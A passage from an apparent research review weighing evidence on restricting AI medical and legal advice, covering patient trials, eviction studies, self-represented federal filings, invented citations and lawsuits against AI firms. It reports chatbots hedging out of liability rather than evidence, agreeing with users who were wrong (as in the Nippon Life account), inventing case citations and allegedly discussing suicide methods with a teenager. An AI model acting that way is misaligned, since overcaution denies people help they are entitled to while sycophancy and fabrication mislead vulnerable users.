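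Bean and colleagues looked for the reasons in the conversations. Many users left out important symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of the conversations, but often alongside wrong ones, and users had trouble telling which to believe. Small changes in wording could also change the advice. Two people described a brain bleed in similar terms, and one was told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

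On these results, the break-even harm rate is zero or lower. Banning the chatbots would have left the participants no worse off on average, which is a stronger argument for restriction than the complaint files from Utah and Arizona. However, the models date from 2024, and the participants did not have the illnesses they were describing. Someone with a real headache can say where it hurts without rereading a written description. The trial also did not test refusals, and a person whose chatbot declines to answer may give up instead of searching the web.

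Newer models still make one of the mistakes behind this result. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four invented cases. Each case began with a vague message, such as one from a patient who was vomiting and blamed food poisoning. Nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be an emergency, but none of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines.

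A patient who wrote "chest hurt" got questions and emergency warnings from all three models. The models' caution therefore seemed to depend on how alarming the first message sounded, which leaves people who play down their symptoms less protected.

When the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice too early. But only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. The test used four cases and no real patients, so it doesn't measure how well the instruction would work in practice, but it suggests that a developer can make a medical chatbot safer by having it ask more questions, without making it refuse more often.

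### Patients who already had a doctor

Two Chinese trials gave chatbots to real patients, all of whom were about to see a doctor. The trials measured what AI adds to professional care, so they are weak evidence of how AI affects people without a doctor.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial, which took place at a public hospital in Sichuan. For a month in 2025, the hospital sent a chatbot link to a random half of the patients who booked online with participating doctors. The researchers compared 11,666 visits by patients with and without access. Most of the hospital's patients come from rural areas, and 44 percent of those in the trial were farmers.

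The chatbot was free and the hospital encouraged patients to use it, but they did so before only 17 percent of the visits for which they had access. Younger people, men and people with jobs were more likely to use it. The trial also left out the third of outpatients who did not book online, probably including many of those least comfortable with technology. Permitting AI advice, and even paying for it, may therefore do little for the people who most need help unless someone also helps them use it.

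The chatbot was very cautious about medicines but not about tests. The table shows how often it added a warning when discussing each subject and how often it recommended the treatment or test without a warning.

| Subject | Added a warning | Recommended with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 90.8% | 3.8% |
| Antibiotics | 87.6% | 7.8% |
| Diagnostic tests | 3.3% | 94.5% |

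Chen and colleagues think liability explains the difference. A patient harmed by a recommended drug might sue the developer, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. Six other models showed the same pattern when the researchers sent them the patients' opening messages. The share of medication advice without a warning varied from 10 to 56 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that developers' choices matter more than medical evidence. But some of the variation comes from how they classified the answers. For example, they counted GPT-4o's phrase "the doctor may prescribe" as a recommendation without a warning.

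The chatbot's caution also affected what doctors did. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points (the average was 87 percent) and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points (the average was 23 percent). Because few patients used the chatbot, the estimated effects on those who did were nearly six times as large, at 27 and 16 points. Drug spending fell, but total spending did not change significantly. The effects occurred mainly with doctors who said they welcomed patients' own knowledge, so patients with less receptive doctors had less to gain.

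This is rare evidence that a chatbot's hedges can change real decisions. But no group used a less cautious chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the caution from the effect of getting advice. It also doesn't show whether patients were healthier. Chinese hospitals have long overprescribed antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been for drugs that patients needed. Patients with access to the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, but the difference was only marginally significant.

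Chen and colleagues warn that unequal use of AI could widen health disparities. That would follow if the chatbot helped its users, which remains uncertain. The trial shows that a free service can still reach people unequally.

The other trial had more success with poorer patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,069 patients and relatives at two hospitals in western China. Of these, 37 percent had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan, and 15 percent had no more than a primary education. A random third used a chatbot on their own before seeing a specialist, and another third used it with help from staff. The chatbot asked about the patient's history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the doctor.

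Consultations took 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot by themselves and 4.4 minutes for those without it. The chatbot's users also rated communication with the doctor as easier (4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4). The time savings were similar at every level of education and income. High-income patients gained less on one measure, since they did not find their doctors significantly more attentive.

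The way the hospitals introduced the chatbot may explain why its benefits spread so evenly. Patients and community health workers helped design it, and it had features for people who read poorly. It also sent its report straight to the doctor, so patients did not have to remember and repeat the advice, a step where many of Bean and colleagues' participants went wrong. Help from staff made no measurable difference.

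Patients may gain less than the results suggest. Participating doctors saw 15 percent more patients per shift than similar colleagues, but waiting times were about the same, and the trial did not measure whether anyone's health improved. Doctors in the comparison group received a report with only the patient's age and sex, so a good paper questionnaire might have saved some of the same time.

Trials that compare chatbots with one another are less useful for judging restrictions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults help preparing for a doctor's visit. People who used a specially designed assistant felt better prepared than those who used a basic chatbot. This result can help developers build better chatbots, but because every group had a chatbot, the study does not show what people would lose without one.

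### Laypeople with legal problems

Nobody seems to have run a trial like Bean and colleagues' for legal problems. Smaller studies suggest that users would have at least one of the same difficulties, which is knowing what to tell the model.

In *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6 percent of the details that experts considered important. The other students included 68.1 percent, in messages that were nearly as long. The sample is tiny. Tenants know their own cases far better than the students knew the ones they read about, but they are also more upset, and many have less education.

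*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks hide this difficulty. The test questions give the relevant facts in order and leave out the irrelevant ones, which is much of what a lawyer does for a client. A high score therefore shows how well a model can help a landlord's lawyer, but the model may be much less useful to a tenant who gives it a rambling account. In an experiment the paper cites, laypeople and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts for a mock online court. Retired judges who did not know the writers' backgrounds generally rated the laypeople's claims lower, though there were exceptions in both directions.

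Lou and Shin worry that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because better legal reasoning helps most with clearly organized questions. They also cite research in which models filled in missing facts with assumptions 41 percent of the time. But good follow-up questions from a model could replace some of the work a lawyer does in sorting the facts. Zhou and colleagues tested 34 models and found that poorly written requests reduced performance only modestly, although those requests were not about real legal disputes. Better models could plausibly widen the gap in legal advice, but by how much is unknown.

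### An eviction website that did not help

The most direct warning about giving tenants advice comes from a trial that did not use AI. Researchers sent some tenants facing eviction in an Arizona court a link to a website where they could look up their case, explore possible defenses, download arguments to use in court and have the site fill in their answer to the landlord. This is much of what a tenant might ask a chatbot to do.

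*Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, 2025) reports that giving tenants a link to self-help materials improved neither attendance at hearings nor case results. Hispanic tenants who received the link were more likely to face an eviction order, and tenants of corporate landlords who received it were less likely to have the landlord drop the case. *Eviction by Design* (Bernal, 2019), which appears to describe the same experiment, found that tenants who received the materials were more likely to owe their landlords more money.

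The researchers suspect that the website changed how tenants behaved. Many corporate landlords seem to file for eviction to collect rent, and drop the case once the tenant pays or settles. A tenant who learns about defenses may instead fight the case, too poorly to win but hard enough that the landlord insists on eviction. If so, accurate legal advice can do harm. Before recommending a defense, an assistant would need to ask whether the tenant could pay and what the landlord wanted, and questions like these turn information into advice.

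The findings about particular groups are less certain than the overall result, because researchers who compare many groups will find some differences by chance. The idea that landlords retaliated is a guess. The overall result measures the effect of sending tenants a link, not of using the website. If only a few tenants opened the link, the website could have helped them without visibly changing the average.

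### Legal professionals and law students

Trials with professionals show what a landlord's side might gain from AI help while a tenant's assistant hedges, but they can't show how the tenant would do with the same tool.

In 2024, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz published a trial in which law students did legal drafting with and without GPT-4. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), the trial had 59 students, and GPT-4 saved them a lot of time with little or no change in quality. Where quality did improve, the weakest students' work improved most, but fast and slow workers saved about the same amount of time.

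Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) then gave 127 law students six realistic tasks to do with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that bases its answers on legal sources. Both tools cut the time students needed by 12 to 37 percent, depending on the task and tool, according to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI at work. o1-preview improved quality more, especially for weaker students, but its users also included more invented material. Students using Vincent AI included about as little as those without AI.

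These results are encouraging for small law firms and could eventually lower their clients' bills. But the students received the facts in writing and had learned what a legal document should contain. A tenant using AI without a lawyer has to decide which facts to include and may not recognize a case the AI invented.

Legal aid workers serve people who can't pay for a lawyer. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 of these workers paid AI tools for up to two months. Ninety percent of participants later said they were more productive, and 75 percent intended to keep using AI. They mostly used the tools for lower-risk work, such as summarizing documents, writing first drafts and putting legal language into plain English.

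Everyone in the trial had AI tools, and a randomly chosen group also received office hours, examples from colleagues and other support, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid*. The group with support did significantly better. The trial is therefore good evidence that support helps people use AI. It is much weaker evidence that AI made them more productive, because it had no group working without AI and relied on participants' own opinions of their productivity. It also did not count how many more clients they served, which matters to the people whom legal aid offices turn away.

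At the outset, men used AI tools much more than women did and thought more highly of them. When the trial ended, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between men's and women's results, though a group of 91 is small enough to hide a moderate one. The change still suggests that some gaps in AI use come from how organizations introduce it and are not permanent.

AI can also help people who never ask anyone for advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* tested a tool that helps reviewers look for legal errors in debt collection cases before a court rules against a defendant who did not respond. In a randomized trial, reviewers with the tool were faster and more accurate. Restrictions on consumer assistants do not affect such a tool, and defendants do not need to be good with computers, or even know that the case contains a mistake, to benefit from it.

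### Whether AI help narrows gaps

The law students' results fit a pattern that has led many people to expect AI to narrow differences in skill. In another trial, described in *AI and jobs*, students who spoke English as a second language gained the most in both speed and quality. If the same were true of advice, restricting consumer assistants would hurt the least educated users most.

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and gave the others a standard business guide. After several months, the AI had not changed revenue or profit on average. But the owners whose businesses had been doing better at the start gained 15 percent or more, while the weaker performers did 8 to 10 percent worse than similar owners without the AI.

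An early version of the paper suggested that the weaker performers had asked for help with harder problems. The kind of help probably matters too. In the law student trials, the researchers supplied the facts and graded a document that the AI could largely write, so a weak student could hand in something close to the AI's draft. A shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales gets a list of suggestions and must pick one that suits the shop, pay for it and carry it out. The shopkeeper's results therefore depend more on good judgment, which the AI does not supply.

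The effect of AI help also depends on what the model can do. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' work on tasks it could do well, and helped the weaker consultants most. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those working without it. Today's models could handle many tasks that GPT-4 could not, which should make such mistakes rarer. But with a better model, a shopkeeper or tenant may still lack the money to act on its advice.

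A legal problem usually involves both kinds of task. Writing an answer to an eviction suit is like the students' drafting, if the assistant first gets the facts. Deciding whether to fight or settle is more like running a shop, and the Arizona website may have hurt tenants in making this decision. AI might therefore narrow gaps in paperwork but widen them in strategy. No trial has tested this directly, and the explanation comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

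If that is right, hedging can make inequality worse. When an assistant lists five possible defenses and recommends an attorney, the tenant still has to choose among the defenses and write the answer, which is easier for someone who has dealt with courts before. Forbidding the assistant to draft documents would remove the kind of help that most benefited weaker performers in the trials and leave the kind that is more useful to experienced people.

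An AI assistant can help poorer users more than better-off users and still widen the gap between the two groups if a smaller share of poorer people use it. Suppose using an assistant raises poorer tenants' chance of keeping their homes by 20 percentage points and better-off tenants' chance by 10. If 10 percent of poorer tenants and 30 percent of better-off tenants use it, the average gain is 2 points for the poorer group and 3 for the better-off group. A trial in which everyone receives an AI and uses it would miss this difference in usage.

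### Following people to an outcome

Few of these trials compare the options a lawmaker or AI company must choose between, which are usually a chatbot that gives tailored advice and a vaguer one that a restriction would leave in its place. Bean and colleagues compared chatbots mostly with search engines, and the Chinese trials compared a chatbot with the usual preparation for an appointment. Most trials also end when the participant hands in an answer or leaves the doctor's office, so they don't measure later outcomes, such as whether a tenant keeps their home.

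A trial in Los Angeles shows how researchers could measure that. In 2023, nearly 92 percent of landlords in the county's eviction cases had lawyers, compared with about 14 percent of tenants, and more than half of tenants did not file an answer, according to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). The trial, registered in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026), covers 20,000 cases. The last digit of the case number determines which tenants receive a redesigned notice, online access to their documents, a link for filing an answer or text-message reminders.

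Court records will show which tenants answered the lawsuit, which lost by default and whose landlords obtained an eviction order. The researchers also hope to use credit records and phone locations to find out whether tenants moved and how their finances changed. None of the measures they are testing is a chatbot, though Stanford's team plans to evaluate an AI tool that directs people to legal help.

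With about 2,000 cases in each of two groups, the researchers expect to be able to detect a 4.3-percentage-point difference in the share of tenants who file an answer. In a similar trial of a chatbot, if only 17 percent of the tenants offered it used it, as in Sichuan, it would have to raise the filing rate among users by about 25 points to produce that difference. At that rate of use, detecting a 10-point improvement among users would take nearly 13,000 cases in each group.

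An AI company could run a smaller trial by including only tenants who had already asked its assistant about an eviction. It could randomly give each tenant a general or a tailored answer and, with their permission, check court records months later. Because nearly all of these tenants would use the help being tested, 2,000 people in each group might be enough. The result would not apply to tenants who wouldn't think to ask a chatbot, and the company would have to be willing to publish it even if the tailored answers did harm.

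## Court dockets, sanctions and enforcement records

Court records lack the comparison groups of a controlled experiment, but they cover real disputes and follow many of them to the end. They show that more people have gone to federal court without a lawyer since chatbots appeared, and that judges have caught hundreds of them citing nonexistent cases. It is harder to tell how much of this AI caused, and whether these people would have been better off without it.

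### The rise in plaintiffs without lawyers

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analyzed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoner petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 11.33 percent of the cases before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and 16.94 percent after it. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, their share had reached 22.3 percent. The average number of cases they filed per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number filed with a lawyer fell by 3 percent.

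Cohen-Sasson used an interrupted time series to account for any rise in the share already under way before ChatGPT's release. This method fits a trend to the earlier quarters and tests whether the later ones depart from it, through a sudden jump or a change in slope. The jump at ChatGPT's release was 1.09 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the slope steepened by 0.73 points per quarter, and by the end of the period the share was about eight points above the old trend. This gradual change fits a technology that people adopted over several years. Adjusting for the COVID-19 pandemic made almost no difference.

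In another test that held court district and type of case constant, the odds that a plaintiff had no lawyer were 1.36 times as high after ChatGPT's release as before. The raw percentages imply a ratio of about 1.6, so some but not most of the rise comes from a shift toward courts and types of case in which people often represent themselves.

The share of self-represented plaintiffs rose from 28 to 36 percent in civil rights cases and from 11 to 20 percent in the "other statutory" category, which covers suits under many federal laws. It barely changed in intellectual property cases and fell in Social Security and immigration cases. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar pattern in overlapping data. The growth was concentrated in the kinds of cases that people often brought without a lawyer before AI, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and there was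 almost none in patent and securities cases.

There is little sign that these plaintiffs were suing alone instead of hiring lawyers. Cases filed with a lawyer also increased in civil rights, and in the other statutory category such cases had begun to fall before ChatGPT was released. Lawyers could have lost some clients and gained others, which these totals would not show, but most of the additional plaintiffs probably would not have sued at all if they had not sued alone.

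### Detecting AI-style complaints

Filing counts do not show who used AI. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of it in 12,842 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) filed by self-represented plaintiffs in the civil rights and other statutory categories. Compared with human writing, AI prose tends to have sentences of more even length and a more varied vocabulary, and to use certain words more often. The study ranked every complaint from 0 to 1 on each of these three features and flagged those whose ranks added up to more than 2.25, an average above the 75th percentile.

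Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so the useful figure is the increase in the flagged share, which was 13.9 percentage points for complaints written without a form, 4.3 points for those on a court's standard form, and 9.8 points for both together. These figures probably leave out a good deal of AI use, because a plaintiff who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint in their own words would not be flagged.

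The flagged share rose almost exactly in step with ChatGPT's weekly user count. This is weak support for the method, because anything that grew steadily over those three years would have done the same. Stronger evidence is that the three features began to appear together. All three were strong in 2.1 percent of complaints before ChatGPT and 8.3 percent after, which is 2.6 times the share expected if the features were unrelated.

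The flag is still sometimes wrong about individual complaints. In cases that had ended, 17.5 percent of the freely written complaints were flagged. Given an increase of 13.9 points, this suggests that perhaps a fifth of them would have been flagged without any help from AI.

### How the flagged cases ended

The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely after ChatGPT's release.

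| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The first row is evidence against the idea that AI mainly helps habitual litigants sue more often, though a plaintiff new to the sample could have sued before in another kind of case or in a state court. The win rates are too uncertain to compare, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, and plaintiffs won about three of them. The gap in dismissals is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may change because many recent cases are still open and cases that judges dismiss quickly finish first.

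Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations for it. Federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot can easily add citations but not facts the user never mentioned. AI may also bring weaker cases to court, because people who would once have given up before writing anything now file. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could persuade someone that a poor case is a good one.

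The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for restrictions. If AI causes good claims to fail, a restriction could save some of them. If AI instead adds weak claims that nobody would otherwise have filed, it has not deprived those plaintiffs of a win. A restriction would then spare the losing plaintiffs the expense of a lawsuit, but it would also keep out the few who would have won.

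Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. Among those that finished within 180 days, the share that judges dismissed rose from about 60 to 63 percent, and the share that settled rose from 20 to 23 percent. This is consistent with Cohen-Sasson's result, since if 14 percent of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

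The absolute numbers changed much more. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or about two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. Defendants sometimes pay to end a weak case, so a settlement doesn't show that the claim was good, but some of the additional plaintiffs did get something.

### Whether the new plaintiffs are poor

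Neither study has data on income, but Cohen-Sasson used fee waivers as a rough substitute. Suing in federal court costs $405, and plaintiffs who swear they can't afford it can ask to file without paying in advance. Waivers appeared in 27.3 percent of the flagged cases and 24.4 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among all self-represented plaintiffs, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3 percent before ChatGPT to 35.9 percent after it. Cohen-Sasson concludes that the surge is not concentrated among people with the tightest finances.

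If these percentages apply to the quarterly counts, the number of plaintiffs with waivers rose 31 percent even though their share fell, from about 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter. The number without waivers rose 72 percent, from about 2,400 to 4,120. Use of the courts thus grew faster in the better-off group, much as younger and employed patients in Sichuan were more likely to use a free chatbot. Roughly a quarter of the additional plaintiffs had waivers. The other three quarters were not necessarily well off, because many people who can pay the $405 filing fee still can't afford a lawyer to run a federal lawsuit.

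Federal courts are also a poor place to look for people like Rosa. State courts handle more than 90 percent of civil cases, and Lou and Shin cite an estimate that about three quarters of the 20 million cases filed there each year involve at least one side without a lawyer. Rosa would also be a defendant, and Shah and Levy found that self-represented plaintiffs account for almost all of the federal rise. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from about 4,650 a year before ChatGPT to 3,896 in fiscal 2025. Neither study can show whether chatbots have led more tenants to answer an eviction suit.

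### Other explanations for the rise

ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, so researchers have no comparison group of courts where it was unavailable. Both studies include the caveat that they do not prove AI caused the rise.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes two other causes, economic hardship and weaker federal enforcement. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, but hardship fits the court data poorly because people who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, and the growth is in people who sue. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions and the Justice Department's civil rights division had frozen new cases, so some people may have sued because the government no longer would. Weaker enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025, the largest in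 any year, but not the growth in 2023 and 2024.

Georgetown Law distrusts AI-writing detectors, which can wrongly flag people whose first language is not English. The commercial detector that Shah and Levy used does not seem to have this problem on a large scale, since it flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It flagged 18 percent of a sample from early 2026, but that sample included complaints by lawyers, so the figure is not the share of self-represented people who use AI.

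The clearest link between AI and new lawsuits comes from Vermont. Self-represented plaintiffs there filed about 45 federal cases a year before 2022 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking a judge to order the government to decide applications, some of which had been pending for two years or more. They had shared instructions online. In one widely read guide, the writer had Microsoft's free Copilot draft the complaint, then paid a lawyer on a freelancing website $150 to improve it.

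The Vermont cases are a good example of what a restriction could take away. Each applicant had a real grievance that a few standard paragraphs could describe, and hiring a lawyer for the whole case would have cost far more. A lawyer's review can also be cheap when thousands of people have the same problem. But Vermont accounts for less than half a percentage point of the national share in any year, so it can't explain the rise elsewhere.

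### Who pays for the extra lawsuits

A plaintiff whose case fails may lose the filing fee, months of effort and sometimes the chance to bring the claim again. The defendant has to pay for a lawyer, although the cost is limited in the nearly half of flagged cases that ended before the defendant had filed an answer. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, employers' lawyers say that workers who use AI send many filings and complex document requests, which lengthen cases and raise settlements. These lawyers speak for one side, and a higher settlement may mean that a worker with a good claim got closer to what it was worth.

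The courts' extra work is easier to measure. Shah and Levy counted docket entries (the individual filings, orders and notices in a case) during each case's first 180 days. By spring 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 percent more entries per court than before ChatGPT. There were more of these cases, and the average number of entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases where both sides had lawyers, it rose from 18.2 to 22.5. This would fit the worry that when both sides use AI, they produce more paperwork but get the same results, but the entries don't show who used AI.

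Other litigants have not had to wait longer so far, even though Congress sets the number of federal judges and current guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI. The share of cases that ended within 180 days was about the same as before the pandemic, both for self-represented people and for those with lawyers. Judges and clerks may be working harder or spending less time on each case. If they are reading more quickly, the people most likely to suffer are those with a good claim and a badly organized complaint, whether or not they used AI.

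### Invented citations

The most visible harm from legal AI is a citation to a case that does not exist. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight successive default models of free ChatGPT to write 92 legal documents each, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match. The rate of invented citations fell from around 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. At that rate, a document with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one invented citation.

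The study did not cover models from 2026, which may do better. But newer models in the study also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. A lawyer can look them up in a commercial database, while a tenant has to rely on less complete free archives. AI can help check citations, but not yet reliably. GPT-5, given search tools and excerpts with planted errors, caught 84.4 percent of the errors. However, its overall score implies that only about two in five of its warnings were correct, so a tenant who believed every warning would delete many good citations.

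Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions, normally limited to those in which a judge found or implied that someone relied on material that AI had invented. It therefore omits inventions that nobody noticed, those that judges noticed but did not mention, and all the AI-assisted filings that contained none. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 decisions on October 12, 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Self-represented people were responsible for the errors in 885 of the American cases (59 percent) and lawyers in 587 (39 percent). The number involving errors by lawyers grew from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

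Lawyers therefore make this mistake often, but the split doesn't show whether they or self-represented people make it more often per filing. If the database covered only federal courts, where about 17 percent of plaintiffs recently represented themselves, self-represented people would appear to have been caught about seven times as often per case. But the database also covers state courts, where self-representation is much more common, so the true ratio could be far lower.

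An invented case may also be less likely to be caught when the other side has no lawyer. When a self-represented tenant cites one, the landlord's lawyer has the tools and a reason to look for it. If the landlord's lawyer cites one, the tenant will probably not notice, and the error enters the database only if the judge or a clerk catches it. The database therefore probably misses many of the errors that hurt people without lawyers most, those made by their opponents.

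Some errors by lawyers come from products made for lawyers, such as Westlaw's or Lexis's, and restricting ChatGPT would not prevent these. About 30 to 40 of the 587 entries name such a product, though most entries do not identify the tool.

### Penalties for lawyers and for people without one

Judges are gentler with self-represented people than with lawyers. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 entries for lawyers (27 percent). The median was $3,000 and the maximum $110,204, including orders to pay the other side's legal fees. By March 2026, at least 24 self-represented people in the United States had received monetary sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. June figures in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) imply about 635 entries for self-represented people, so around 4 percent had led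 to a monetary sanction. Most of the others led to a warning or a lost argument. In one Massachusetts case, the judge struck the motion but let the plaintiff file it again.

Self-represented plaintiffs filed some 73,000 federal cases between ChatGPT's release and September 2025. If AI wrote about a tenth of the complaints, as the combined figure of 9.8 percent suggests, it was used in about 7,000 of these cases. With 24 fines in all American courts, the risk would be roughly one fine for every 300 such cases. This is well below the 1 percent risk in Amir and colleagues' example of Joe and the canceled flight. The true risk is probably lower still, because the 24 fines also include those imposed on defendants and in state courts.

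But the risk is growing. More than half of the 24 fines have come since the start of December 2025, and the largest was over $66,000. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that fabrications are often only one reason for a sanction, and that many of the people fined are also vexatious litigants, who sue repeatedly without good grounds. An ordinary user who makes one honest mistake is therefore unlikely to face a large penalty. But even a $1,000 fine, which a law firm could treat as a business expense, could leave a tenant unable to pay the next month's rent.

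Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who studied the database, called it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by free or cheap AI tools (Willison, 2025). The entries show that AI gave these people false information and that a judge noticed, but not whether the AI left them worse off overall, because they do not record whether the rest of the filing helped or what the person would have written alone.

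### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life, an insurer, in January 2024. About a year later, she asked about reopening the case, and her lawyer replied that the signed release ruled it out. According to Nippon, she then gave the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit," and ChatGPT said she had. She dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports Nippon's claim that 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices followed. When the court denied the request to reopen, she used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit.

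Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, in one of the first cases to test whether a chatbot's maker can be liable for the unauthorized practice of law. The insurer also accuses OpenAI of interfering with a settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process. It seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

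In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The company described ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice but lacks the knowledge and intent needed to help anyone abuse the courts. Nippon replied that OpenAI, not ChatGPT, is the defendant, and that companies are responsible for the products they make. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026 (Kalish, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026), so no court has decided whether Nippon's account is true or whether OpenAI broke the law.

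Kalish thinks a friend who gave the same help would plainly have broken Illinois law. But Nippon has made its case harder by relying on a statute from the 1800s written for unlicensed individuals. A 1917 law bars corporations from providing legal services and seems to fit OpenAI better, but Nippon did not invoke it.

If the account is accurate, Dela Torre had a lawyer whose advice was right and replaced the lawyer with a chatbot that told her what she wanted to hear. The case for restricting advice is strongest for people in this position. But the insurer is the one seeking compensation, and Dela Torre would get nothing if it won. A win would also give other companies that face self-represented opponents a reason to sue AI developers. OpenAI might respond by stopping its chatbot from drafting court papers for anyone, which would most harm users who have no lawyer. Training the model to disagree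 with users when their lawyers are right would be a much narrower remedy.

### The DoNotPay order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has acted against one company that sold automated legal help, DoNotPay, which had advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer." In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC said the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal documents. Under an order that became final in early 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may no longer claim without evidence that the service works as well as a professional.

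DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC objected to unsupported advertising and did not estimate how many subscribers lost cases or money because of bad documents. The alleged harm is that people paid for a quality of help the company had no basis for promising. Subscribers who chose the service because they couldn't afford a lawyer were the least able to bear that loss.

The order lets DoNotPay keep helping people with legal problems. Like a ban on fake credentials, it does almost no harm to honest users, and it gives a company a reason to measure how good its advice is. It would not cover a free chatbot that makes no promises about quality.

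### Suits over health advice and self-harm

Users and their families have also sued. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. The pastor allegedly put off seeing a doctor because of this advice, until suffering a massive pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the lungs). If this is true, the chatbot did harm by replacing medical care. That harm would have been smaller, or absent, for someone who could not have seen a doctor anyway.

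The most serious suits concern suicide. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over her son's death. A judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025, and Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The settlement did not establish whether the Character.AI chatbot caused the first death, and the claims about ChatGPT's role in the second were still unproven when OpenAI replied.

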